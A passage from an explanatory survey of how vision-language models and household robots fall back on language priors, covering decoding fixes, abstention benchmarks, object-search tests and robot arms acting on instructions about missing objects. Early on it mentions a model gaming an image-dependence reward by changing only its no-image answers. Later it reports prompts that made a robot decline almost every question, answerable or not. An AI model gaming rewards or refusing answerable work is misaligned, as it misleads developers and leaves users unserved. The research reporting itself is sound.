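Developers can also use the later training of a vision-language model to make its answers depend on the image. In preference training, they can use "green" with a photograph of a green banana as the preferred example, and the same answer with a different photograph as the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, they can reduce the reward when the model gives the same answer after the image is removed.

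Such a penalty discourages some right answers that should stay the same without the image, such as "yellow" for a yellow banana. A model can also avoid the penalty by changing only its answers when the photograph is missing, for example by always answering "purple" then. Its answers about real photographs could stay as bad as before. Teaching it to reply that there is no image would at least make the changed behaviour useful.

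More dependence on the image doesn't guarantee better answers. In Long and colleagues' experiment with attention, image use rose far more than accuracy did. A developer who uses this kind of reward should therefore test the same trained model's accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, and compare the model with a control trained on randomly chosen images or rewards.

### Subtracting the scores from a distorted image

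Visual contrastive decoding requires no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice for each token, once with the real image *v* and once with a copy *v*′ covered in random noise. They found that noise makes the model fall back on usual answers. For a black banana, the probability of "black" dropped as the noise increased, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". They therefore subtract the noisy scores:

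new probabilities = softmax[(1 + *α*) × score(*y* | *v*, *x*) − *α* × score(*y* | *v*′, *x*)]

Here *y* is a possible next token, *x* is the question and the answer so far, and the scores are the model's raw outputs before the softmax. Leng and colleagues set *α* to 1, so the method doubles the scores from the real image and subtracts those from the noisy one.

The table illustrates this with invented scores for a choice between "yellow" and "green". The scores from the noisy copies are the same in both cases because neither copy shows the fruit clearly.

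| Photograph | Real scores (yellow, green) | Noisy scores (yellow, green) | New scores (yellow, green) | Answer before | Answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green banana | 2.0, 1.5 | 3.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | "Yellow", 62% | "Green", 73% |
| Yellow banana in dim light | 2.0, 1.2 | 3.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.4 | "Yellow", 69% | "Green", 60% |

The method corrects the first answer but makes the second wrong, because it favours whichever answer gained more from the real image, even when the usual answer is right.

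Leng and colleagues also discard every token whose original probability is less than a tenth of the highest, to stop the subtraction from promoting absurd words. They reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, the yes/no test about objects, with models such as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traced those gains to two other causes. The first is a shift towards answering "yes". With noisy images, LLaVA-v1.5-7B mostly answered "no", so subtracting the scores from those images made it answer "yes" more often. Half the right answers on POPE are "yes", so the shift helps a model that answers "yes" too rarely and harms one that does so too often.

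| POPE questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO photographs, random absent objects: ordinary decoding | 39.2% | 87.1% |
| The same, with contrastive decoding | 46.4% | 88.6% |
| GQA photographs, likely absent objects: ordinary decoding | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| The same, with contrastive decoding | 63.3% | 78.0% |

Yin and colleagues got comparable gains by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, which doesn't make a model rely more on the image. A push towards "yes" would also make a robot searching for a kettle more likely to report one that isn't there.

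The other cause is the rule for discarding tokens, which removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Leng and colleagues' baseline picked each token at random according to its probability. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so random picking would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The rule removes "yes", so the model always answers "no", as it would if it always took the most probable token. The rule alone, without any subtraction, produced nearly all of the gain over random picking.

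*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) later extended the criticism beyond yes/no questions, reporting that contrastive decoding was also ineffective when models wrote freely. The subtraction raised the scores of invented objects as often as it lowered them, and benchmark scores stayed the same or improved when random noise replaced it.

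The method may also interfere with abstention. A noisy image should make "I can't see it" more likely, so subtracting the noisy scores would make that reply less likely. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) proposes computing the image's effect separately from the instruction's, so that the contrast can support a justified refusal as well as a correct answer.

### Worked examples in the prompt

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested putting solved examples before the question. Before asking how many legs a three-legged peacock has, for example, they might show a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct count. Their test covers leg counts, colours, traffic sign shapes, the direction an object faces and how two objects are arranged. It has 650 images in which the usual answer is right and 510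 in which it is wrong. The examples included both kinds, with the possible answers balanced where the data allowed, so that a model couldn't score well by copying the most frequent answer.

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

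The gains were largest on images where the usual answer was wrong. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, improved by 27.2 points on those images and 2.9 on the others. If the examples had only taught the model the answer format, both groups should have improved by similar amounts.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence that recognising a familiar subject triggers the usual answer. They identified the image tokens that the model had come to represent as "peacock" and blocked them while it answered. Without any examples, this raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the counting task from 40.9% to 58.8% and helped more than blocking the same number of random tokens.

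The examples don't give a model a skill it lacks. When models counted 8 to 16 plain shapes, the examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others. Smaller models benefited less, and Qwen3-VL-8B got worse at judging the direction of unusually placed objects. The gains held on a larger version of the test. However, the examples normally came from the same task as the question, so a household assistant that gets all kinds of questions would need a way to choose suitable ones.

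The examples can also make ordinary answers worse. In leg counting, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on normal ones. At those rates, the examples improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the animals are abnormal, and no home will have that many. They make more sense for tasks such as inspecting damaged stove knobs, where unusual cases are common or especially important.

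Examples also make requests longer and slower to process. With Claude models, 16 images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would add more than 20,000 tokens to a request. Storing the processed examples for reuse can reduce the processing time.

### A second look when an object seems to be missing

In the selective review that Guo and colleagues tested in September 2026, the model is told to check for an object only when a classifier flags it as absent, so only suspicious questions require extra computation. The classifier uses the routing probabilities of a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer into many small networks called experts. In each layer, a router gives every token a probability for each expert. For a question about a dog, the classifier receives the probabilities for the word "dog" from all layers, a total of 6,144 numbers in Qwen3-VL-30B.

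The next table separates photographs with the object from edited ones without it, for two sets of images. The classifier was trained on images from GQA but not on any from OBER.

| Qwen3-VL-30B | Usual prompt | Check every time | Check when flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GQA, object absent | 37.2% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| GQA, object present | 96.3% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| OBER, object absent | 66.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
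| OBER, object present | 100.0% | 94.8% | 95.3% |

Instructing the model to check every time brings nearly the whole benefit for absent objects and needs no access to the model's internals. A vaguer request to inspect the image carefully helped less. Adding the classifier protects answers about objects that are present and avoids about half the extra requests on GQA.

That protection mostly disappeared on OBER, where the classifier wrongly flagged 79 of the 115 photographs that contained the object. Its threshold came from GQA and didn't suit the new images. Because of such false alarms, the method would lower overall accuracy on OBER-like images unless more than about 14% of questions concerned absent objects, compared with about 2% on GQA. A developer would therefore have to reset the threshold with photographs from the home where the robot will work. Gemma-4-26B also improved, by 13.4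 points on GQA but only 1.4 on OBER, where it was already right 93.9% of the time.

The questions followed fixed templates, and a simple program found the object's name in each. Everyday speech, such as "did I leave it on the counter?", would be harder to handle.

### Choosing by access

Someone who can train the model should probably start with the data. They could add pairs of similar photographs with different answers, as Goyal and colleagues did, and photographs of the home with objects removed. There is too little evidence that question-only branches work outside VQA-CP to make them a first choice. With access to the weights, they can also use selective review, and Rep2Act if the system should decline questions too.

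Contrastive decoding may be technically possible with a service that provides output probabilities but not weights, if it returns scores for all plausible tokens. However, the later tests give little reason to use it. The probabilities are more useful for setting a confidence threshold, and the developer should have the model take the most probable token when the answer is a single word.

When only the prompt can be changed, the best-supported step is to have the model check that an object is present before it answers a question about the object's colour, place or state. Adding worked examples to the prompt is worth trying for a narrow task in which unusual cases matter. Both changes need to be tested on ordinary photographs as well as altered ones, because either can make a model less likely to report what is plainly visible.

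## Robots that answer questions and search for objects in a home

A system that has examined a whole photograph and found no kettle can say the picture doesn't show one, but a robot often can't say the same about a kitchen, because it may have seen only part of the room, or seen all of it yesterday, before someone moved the kettle. Unlike the photo system, though, the robot can go and look. Nanowerk's *Search robot thinks for itself* (2026) describes a robot from the Technical University of Munich, essentially a camera on a wheeled pole, that looks around a kitchen for misplaced glasses and builds a three-dimensional image of the room.

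The right answer to "Where is the kettle?" therefore depends on what the robot has seen and when, as in these invented cases.

| What the robot has seen | Justified answer | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kettle on the counter, a minute ago | "On the counter" | None |
| The kettle on the counter, yesterday | "It was on the counter yesterday" | Go and check |
| The whole kitchen just now, with no kettle | "There's no kettle in the kitchen" | Try another room |
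| Half the kitchen, with no kettle | "I haven't found it yet" | Keep looking |
| Nothing of the kitchen | "I haven't been in the kitchen" | Go there |

A robot needs a complete and recent search to support the claim "There's no kettle in the kitchen," but it can truthfully say "I haven't seen a kettle" even if it has never left the hall. If it treats "not yet seen" as "absent," it will send people looking for things that are where they left them. A robot that relies on a language prior may answer without checking and name the place where kettles usually stand.

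### Questions that people ask

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the danger with a hypothetical example in which an elderly person asks a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never been in the bathroom, but it answers that the floor is dry. This error is plausible because a language prior would favour "dry".

Wu and colleagues wanted to find out how often people ask questions that a robot shouldn't answer. They showed 50 non-experts videos from a camera moving through indoor spaces, and collected 500 questions. Two annotators tried to answer each question from the video, and a third expert settled disagreements. They judged that 162 of the questions (32.4%) had no reliable answer as posed.

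This is only a rough guide to what a household would ask, because the participants were looking at strangers' rooms and had no use for the answers. People at home might word their questions more carefully or ask more often about rooms the robot hasn't visited. Wu and colleagues noticed vaguer wording among older participants, but only 11 of the 50 were over 35.

They sorted the reasons for abstaining into five categories. The table gives an example of each, along with the abstention recall of two models and of people.

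| Reason to abstain | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actionability limitation: someone would have to handle an object | "What is inside the box in the center of the living room?" | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Referential underspecification: several things fit the description | "What is on the white cabinet?", with several in view | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
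| Information unavailability: the recording lacks the evidence | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| False presupposition: the question has a false premise | "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?", with no bear | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Preference dependence: the answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All questions | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

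These scores come from AbstainEQA, a test that Wu and colleagues released in December 2025. It pairs 1,636 questions that call for abstention with 1,636 answerable ones from an earlier test, OpenEQA. The two kinds can differ by only a few words. For example, "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?" has one answer, but "What is the object on the wall?" has no single answer if several things hang there. A language model rephrased every question in five ways, which gave 16,360 examples.

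GPT-4o graded the replies and counted any that offered an answer as a failure to abstain, even a hedged one such as "Most likely red". By that rule, "Probably dry, but I haven't been in the bathroom" would fail, although a person would find the second half useful. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's decisions about abstention matched people's 92% of the time. It identified 85% of the real abstentions, and 95% of the replies it flagged as abstentions were real. If those rates also held for Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, its true abstention recall would be about 48% (42.8 × 0.95 / 0.85), still far below people's.

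Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the six models. GPT-4o reached 32.1%, two small Qwen models 27–29%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer about as rarely on Madhusudhan and colleagues' college-level questions until they told it to assess the evidence first, so the 1.0% probably reflects its default behavior more than what it can detect. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of December 2026 may do better.

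The differences between categories matter more to a household than the overall score. A robot that gives its opinion of a painting does little harm, and even people gave such opinions a quarter of the time. But a robot that describes the wrong white cabinet could mislead someone looking for medicine, and no model declined to answer more than 11% of ambiguous questions like this.

The models did best on questions that the recording lacked the evidence to answer, perhaps because the wording often reveals that they can't be answered. A model doesn't need to examine the vase to tell that a video of an empty room won't show who put it on the table, but it has to check the bed to reject the question about the teddy bear.

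After abstaining, a robot that can talk or move could ask which cabinet the person means, or go to the bathroom and look at the floor.

### How unclear questions affect a search

For 184 of the questions, Wu and colleagues let a simulated robot move through a scanned building to collect more views. They rewrote each question so that it was still about the same object but the robot should abstain from answering, then compared the robot's behaviour on the two versions.

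| Average over 184 questions | Answerable version | Version that calls for abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the target | 77.2% | 61.4% |
| Camera frames processed | 35.9 | 51.4 |
| Path length | 7.8 | 8.3 |

Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a vaguer question gives the robot less information about where to go. Path length changed in both directions, which the average doesn't show. Among 100 successful searches, the path got longer in 44, got shorter in 40, and stayed the same in 16.

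The following counts are calculated from Wu and colleagues' percentages for each category. When the question needed missing evidence or required handling something, the robot travelled further in 20 of 27 cases, even though more looking would not reveal, for example, who had moved a vase. When the question was ambiguous or a matter of taste, the robot cut the search short in 28 of 55 cases and lengthened it in 16. With so few cases the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that a single rule such as "search for longer when unsure" would help with some questions and waste time on others.

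### Larger models, prompts and fine-tuning

Larger models abstained only slightly more often. In the Qwen3-VL family, abstention recall rose from 23.6% with 2 billion parameters to 33.9% with 8 billion, then fell to 31.3% with 32 billion. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's recall further, to 21.7%.

Prompts greatly changed how often a model abstained but hardly affected whether it abstained on the right questions. Wu and colleagues tried a short prompt stating that abstention might be appropriate and a long one listing the five categories. The last column is calculated from their published recall and precision.

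| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct decisions | Answerable questions wrongly declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no added prompt | 28.6% | 60.0% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 75.9% | 59.1% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, long prompt | 61.9% | 60.4% | 41% |
| Exploring robot, no added prompt | 27.2% | 53.3% | 21% |
| Exploring robot, long prompt | 99.5% | 49.7% | 100% |

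With the long prompt, the exploring robot declined practically everything, answerable or not.

Fine-tuning seemed to work much better, but the improvement did not appear to depend on the images. After training on AbstainEQA examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the right decision 86.5% of the time, up from 59.6%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the training images with random ones, the result was 85.9%, and with no images it was 86.5% again. A simple classifier that used only the words in each question also reached 85.9%. Words such as "who" and "design" were enough to predict most of the labels.

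The fine-tuned model therefore gave the same reply to "What shape is the mirror?" whether the room had one mirror or several. It also refused to name a monitor's brand when the logo was in plain view. This is the flaw He and Chen found in several tests with photographs, and it makes a high score after fine-tuning poor evidence that a robot checks what it has seen. Wu and colleagues plan to build a better test, which would use identical questions in different homes, some where the answer is visible and some where it isn't.

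### Searching for something that isn't there

A person may also send a robot to the wrong room to fetch something. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a memory experiment in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven trials. The paper's test, released in April 2026, requires a simulated robot to go to a named room, look for an object, and report whether the object is there.

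The original instructions came from an existing test set in scanned buildings. GPT-3.5 replaced the object in each instruction with a plausible one that was missing from the room's list of objects. For example, "turn off the exhaust fan" in a laundry room became "sit on the stool". An object detector then searched every panoramic image of the room, and if it found a stool, GPT-3.5 had to choose something else. People checked 5% of the results and found errors in fewer than 2%. Each altered instruction is paired with its original, with the same starting point and room, so a robot that always reports "not found" is right exactly half the time.

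One view can be enough to show that an object is present, but showing that it is absent takes a search. Suppose that a robot initially gives a probability *p* that a plate is in the kitchen. It searches a share *f* of the room, and its detector notices a plate in view with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the robot finds nothing, the probability that the plate is in the kitchen becomes:

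*p*(1 − *fd*) / (1 − *pfd*)

If *p* is 80% and the detector is perfect, searching half the kitchen without finding the object lowers the probability that it is there only to 67%, and searching nine-tenths lowers it to 29%. If the detector misses the object half the time, the probability is still 67% after searching the whole kitchen. So the robot has to keep track of how much it has searched and how well its detector works.

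Su and colleagues don't calculate such probabilities, but their score rewards a thorough search. A robot gets zero if it fails to reach the right room or makes the wrong decision. Otherwise its score for that instruction simplifies to:

score = *C* × the smaller of *t*/*r* and *r*/*t*

Here *C* is the share of the room's objects that came into view, *t* is how far the robot travelled in the room, and *r* is the length of a reference search route. If the reference route is 10 metres, a robot that reports "not found" after 2 metres, having seen 40% of the objects, scores 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, even if it is right. A full search scores 1 if it takes 10 metres and 0.5 if it takes 20.

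The formula also gives a score close to zero to a robot that spots the object from the doorway and correctly reports it, because the robot hardly travelled. The separate measures in the next table are therefore easier to interpret than the combined score.

| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Objects seen | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
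| Gemini 2.0 Flash with numbered markers | 39.4% | 22.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 82.8% | 5.6% |

DUET is a navigation network trained on example routes, while the three systems above it in the table use language models to choose each move. ROAM, Su and colleagues' method, combines the two approaches. A version of DUET takes the robot to the room, and then a language model directs the search using image captions, an object detector and an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction.

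ROAM's lead comes mostly from reaching the room and searching it more thoroughly. Once in the right room, it decided correctly in 64% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 66% with GPT-4o, compared with 63% for DUET. The GPT-4o version made more correct decisions overall but had a lower combined score because it travelled more than twice as far in the room. A household that values accuracy over speed might prefer the GPT-4o version.

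Su and colleagues also examined the cases where ROAM with GPT-3.5 reported "not found" about an object that was there. In 55.7% of them, the robot had failed to reach the right room, so it reported the object missing from a room it hadn't seen. Another 31.0% came from problems recognising the object, and 13.3% from a poorly conducted search. Software could prevent many of these errors by allowing "not found" only after the robot has confirmed which room it is in, and otherwise reporting "I couldn't reach the kitchen".

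All these systems used models that were already old at the time of the study, and the robots moved between fixed positions in a simulator. The scores are too low to justify relying on such a system when it answers "not found", but they don't show how well a current model would search a real home.

### How a wrong caption stays in a robot's memory

A robot can't keep re-examining every image it has recorded, so some systems store a written description of each object on a three-dimensional map. DAAAM, a system from MIT, normally selects one good view of each tracked object and has a vision-language model caption it. A language model later uses the map to answer questions.

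If a robot stores a wrong caption for an object, every later answer that uses the caption can be wrong too. Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?* (November 2026) gives the examples of a chimney stored as a squirrel and a wall-mounted defibrillator stored as a fire extinguisher. The robot could then tell a person who urgently asks for the defibrillator that it doesn't know of one. A better language model wouldn't help, because it would get the same wrong caption.

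Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, extend the system to look for doubtful captions. Their version, UQ-DAAAM, captions three views of each object and computes an uncertainty score from two things. One is how probable the captioning model found its own words, and the other is how much the captions differ in meaning. For two captions, leaving out a tiny constant, the score is:

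*u* = ln[*γ*<sub>1</sub>² × *γ*<sub>2</sub>² × (1 − *s*²)], where *γ* = *e*<sup>1 − *p*</sup>

Here *p* is the average probability of the tokens in a caption, and *s* is the cosine similarity of the two captions' meanings, which is 1 when they match. The following values are invented.

| Two captions of one object | *s* | *p* for each | *u* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar meanings, probable words | 0.95 | 0.9 | −1.93 |
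| Similar meanings, less probable words | 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.73 |
| Different meanings, probable words | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

If the score is above a threshold, the system captions up to two more views, choosing those in which the object is large and central. A language model then merges the captions, giving priority to the later ones. These views come from images the robot has already recorded, so it doesn't go back for another look. The researchers are still working on using the scores to choose places to revisit.

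The researchers tested the system on recordings from an outdoor robot, some more than half an hour long, with GPT-5-mini answering questions from the map. Accuracy on descriptive questions rose from 71.1% to 76.1%. Giving the same number of extra views to randomly chosen objects raised it only to 71.6%, so the choice of objects matters. The average error in objects' positions fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, although on the longest recordings it rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres. Position estimates that inaccurate would be useless indoors, and the researchers didn't test the system in homes.

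The extra views brought 92.3% of the doubtful objects below the uncertainty threshold. This figure covers only the objects the system had flagged, although Science X reports that the system resolved about 92% of the objects in the robot's environment. The figure also reflects whether the captions agree, not whether they are right. In one case, a clearer view of a bicycle rack lowered the uncertainty score, but the system still stored the rack as a phone booth.

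The paper's mathematical guarantee calls for the same caution because it assumes that better views tend to produce captions that agree with the earlier ones. Under that assumption, a better view is at least as likely as a worse one to lower the uncertainty score. But if the first three captions all describe a chimney as a squirrel, a correct fourth caption could raise the score. Checking whether captions agree also misses errors caused by language priors, just as checking whether repeated answers agree does.

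An uncertainty score also can't show whether the map is incomplete or out of date. An object that the robot has never seen has no caption to check, and a kettle with three matching captions from yesterday keeps its low uncertainty score after someone moves it. The robot would also need a record of which parts of the home it has viewed, and when, before it could truthfully say that there is no kettle or that the kettle is on the counter.

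## Robots that carry out instructions about missing objects

If a robot wrongly says that the kettle is on the counter, a person can notice the mistake before the robot acts. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may act without first giving an answer that a person could check. If someone asks it for a kettle that isn't there, it may grab a toaster, reach for the spot where kettles stood in its training data, or carry out another task it was trained on.

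### Why the model can't say "I don't see it"

A typical vision-language-action model receives camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position. It outputs a short series of movements, called an action chunk. Each movement might be six numbers for how the gripper moves and turns, and a seventh that opens or closes it. The robot carries out part of the chunk, takes new images and repeats the process. The model can't use these seven numbers to report that there is no food, just as the 2015 classifier couldn't give that answer from its fixed list.

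Vision-language-action (VLA) models can keep a robot still by outputting zero movement, but their training does little to encourage this. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train these models to imitate demonstrations that begin with an instruction and end when the task is complete. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot isn't moving. The training data therefore contains no examples of a robot correctly staying still after receiving an instruction.

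### A real arm with the wrong object in front of it

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, tested instructions about missing objects on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 demonstrations of putting groceries in a bin, always with a single item on the table. Then they put out one item, such as ketchup, and asked for another, such as mustard. The robot should have picked up nothing. In 100 trials per model, Pi-0.5 correctly picked up nothing at most about 40% of the time, and the other three models did so 10–15% of the time.

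In the demonstrations, the instruction always named the only item on the table, so a model could succeed every time by grasping whatever was there. Vo and colleagues describe the result as "almost unconditional grasping". A model fine-tuned on cluttered tables would be more likely to learn to use the names, so these rates partly reflect the training set.

Their remedy uses a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to find the regions of the image that the instruction mentions. The system blanks out everything else before passing the image to the action model. With this step, two of the models refrained from acting about 95% of the time when the object was missing, presumably because the image no longer showed anything to grasp. Trials took 13–14% longer. The step would fail if Qwen3-VL mistook the ketchup for mustard, and models often confuse objects that look alike.

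The other movement experiments described here took place in simulators, mostly LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. The tendency to act regardless of the instruction appears both in simulation and on the real arm, so it seems to carry over to physical robots. The percentages probably don't carry over, because they depend heavily on which tasks a model was trained on and how its training scenes were arranged.

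### Following the words or following the scene

When an instruction mentions a cup, a model with a language prior would reach to where cups usually stand, even if the cameras show no cup there. A model with nearly the opposite fault would recognise the scene and do the usual task there, regardless of the instruction. Both faults could send the arm to the same empty spot, so a tester has to change the scene and the words separately to tell them apart.

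*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in LIBERO. The first test kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had stood in training, although the other object was now there. The sixth, Pi-0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 runs.

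Then they kept the scene and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location of the scene's original task, so they were following the scene and ignoring the words. Pi-0, Pi-0-FAST and, in most runs, Pi-0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in that object's training scenes. This is a language prior that produces a familiar location instead of a familiar answer.

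The training scenes seem to affect which fault appears. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenVLA-OFT carried out a swapped instruction in 97% of runs on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen and only the words identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT ignored swapped instructions on LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects identifies the task. The models on the real arm could also do their training tasks largely without using the words, and they grasped whatever was in view.

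Zhang and colleagues also found causal evidence for the language prior in Pi-0.5. The instruction can affect this model's movements by two routes. The object's name can pass into the image tokens, which helps the model locate the object, or the instruction can pass directly to the part that generates movements. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image tokens reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked.

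So Pi-0.5 often had useful information about where the object was, but the direct route pulled the arm towards the old location. The researchers built a correction from this:

new movement = *v* + 5*v*<sub>g</sub> − *v*<sub>d</sub>

Here *v* is the model's predicted movement at one step of generating a chunk, *v*<sub>g</sub> is the part that disappears when the object's name can't influence how the model processes the image, and *v*<sub>d</sub> is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. Strengthening the image's influence raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on LIBERO-Object scenes with moved objects, while success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. But the requested object was always in the scene. If it were missing, the same change might send the arm to a lookalike.

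### Movements that start the same way

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight models on instructions that can't be carried out. They created 1,413 cases by altering LIBERO instructions so that each one contradicts itself, names an absent object, assumes a false spatial relation or asks for something physically impossible. They ran the models in September and paired each run with a run of the original task from the same starting position.

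When the instruction named an absent object, the models still completed the original task in 64.3% of runs on average, compared with about 90% of the paired normal runs.

The remaining runs might look like refusals, so Hou and colleagues compared the paths of the gripper in each pair:

similarity = *e*<sup>−*d* / 10 cm</sup>

Here *d* is the average gap between the two paths after they are aligned to allow for differences in speed. The researchers looked at pairs, across all four kinds of case, in which the normal run succeeded and the altered one failed. The robot began the altered run much as it would have begun a normal one and diverged later. Over the first 20 actions, the average similarity was 65–85% for every model, a gap of about 2–4 cm, but over the whole run it was only 31–41%, or about 9–12 cm.

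The early figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If a normal run moves the gripper 10 cm in a straight line at a steady speed, an arm that never moved would average no more than 5 cm away from the normal run and score at least 61%. Two other measures rule out motionless arms as the general explanation. In the failed runs, the gripper approached the original target 59–74% as much as in the normal run, on average, compared with 0% for a motionless arm. Its movements were only 13–37% smaller, compared with 100% for a motionless arm.

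Hou and colleagues call this pattern "Failed Persistence", in which the robot keeps pursuing the task and fails for some other reason, such as a missed grasp. The failed runs varied widely, so the term doesn't fit all of them. The measurements also can't establish why the early movements match, although either a familiar scene or familiar words could trigger a practised movement. Testers can't count an unfinished task as a refusal, because the robot may have tried to complete it and failed.

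Telling the models to check the instruction first had mixed effects. It lowered Pi-0-FAST's completion of the original task by 20.8 points when the instruction was impossible, but by 38.8 points when it was possible. No model improved on every measure of movement.

### Starting without an instruction

In October, Jang and colleagues asked whether a robot stays still when it has nothing to do. They tested six checkpoints (trained versions of models) in 200 starting arrangements of one simulated LIBERO kitchen, where ten tasks were possible. They counted a robot as staying still only if its arm moved no more than 5 cm from its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task.

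When given an empty instruction, all six models started moving in every run. Five completed an unrequested task in 30.5–94.0% of runs. Pi-0.5 most often put a bowl on a plate. One version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 turned on the stove in 45 of its 200 runs. SmolVLA completed a task in 2.5% of runs, but it touched the stove before anything else in 198 runs.

The researchers also gave the same GR00T version instructions about absent objects, such as "pick up the banana and put it in the sink". The robot never held still, and it completed some other task in 63.5% of runs. When they gave it a feasible instruction for another task in the scene, it did that task in 92.0% of runs. The robot could therefore use an instruction to choose between tasks, but it still started moving when the instruction was impossible to carry out.

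The researchers tried three remedies. The table shows how often the robot stayed still when the instruction was empty, vague ("do something") or meaningless ("xxx"), and how often it succeeded on ordinary instructions. The fine-tuning results also cover unrelated remarks such as "the sky is blue".

| Remedy | Stayed still | Ordinary success (before → after) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added sentence, SmolVLA | 0% | 75.5% → 1.0% |
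| Added sentence, other five checkpoints | 0% | 92.0–96.0% → 80.0–96.0% |
| Comparison with an empty instruction, Pi-0.5 | 66–100% | 96.0% → 73.5% |
| Comparison with an empty instruction, other five checkpoints | 96–100% | 75.5–96.0% → 67.5–97.0% |
| Fine-tuning, first training run | 87.5–100% | 92.5% → 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning, second training run | 1–57% | 92.5% → 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning, third training run | 25–81% | 92.5% → 94.0% |

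Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" never stopped a robot, and it led three checkpoints to complete more unrequested tasks. The models seem to have used it as more text for choosing a task.

The comparison method generates the model's first action chunk twice, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one. If the two chunks are nearly the same, the instruction had little effect, so the robot holds still. The threshold for the difference between chunks is set above 95% of the differences that random noise alone produces. With Pi-0.5, the method wrongly stopped the robot on 22% of ordinary instructions and failed to stop it in 34% of the "xxx" runs.

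To fine-tune the models, the researchers replaced 15% of the training instructions with empty, vague or random text and made zero movement the correct output for those examples. The fine-tuned models completed no tasks in 1,800 runs with empty, vague or meaningless instructions. But with two of the three models, the arm often drifted more than 5 cm because small movements added up over 300 steps.

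The fine-tuning didn't help with missing objects. All three models started moving every time an instruction named a missing object, and they completed some other task in 66–70% of runs. They had learned to recognize empty or meaningless instructions but not to compare an instruction with the scene. The researchers didn't test the comparison method on missing objects, but an instruction about a missing banana could easily change the first movement enough to pass the check.

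### Planners that write before the robot moves

In some robots, a vision-language model writes a plan and a separate controller carries it out. A written plan can include a statement such as "I don't see a rubber duck". In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested how often planners write something like this. In May they gave six models 6,069 instructions about still images from robot datasets, without running a robot. The test mostly covers handling objects, whereas AbstainEQA covers questions and VLN-NF covers searches. The planner should have abstained in every case, for one of eight reasons. The table shows how often each model abstained.

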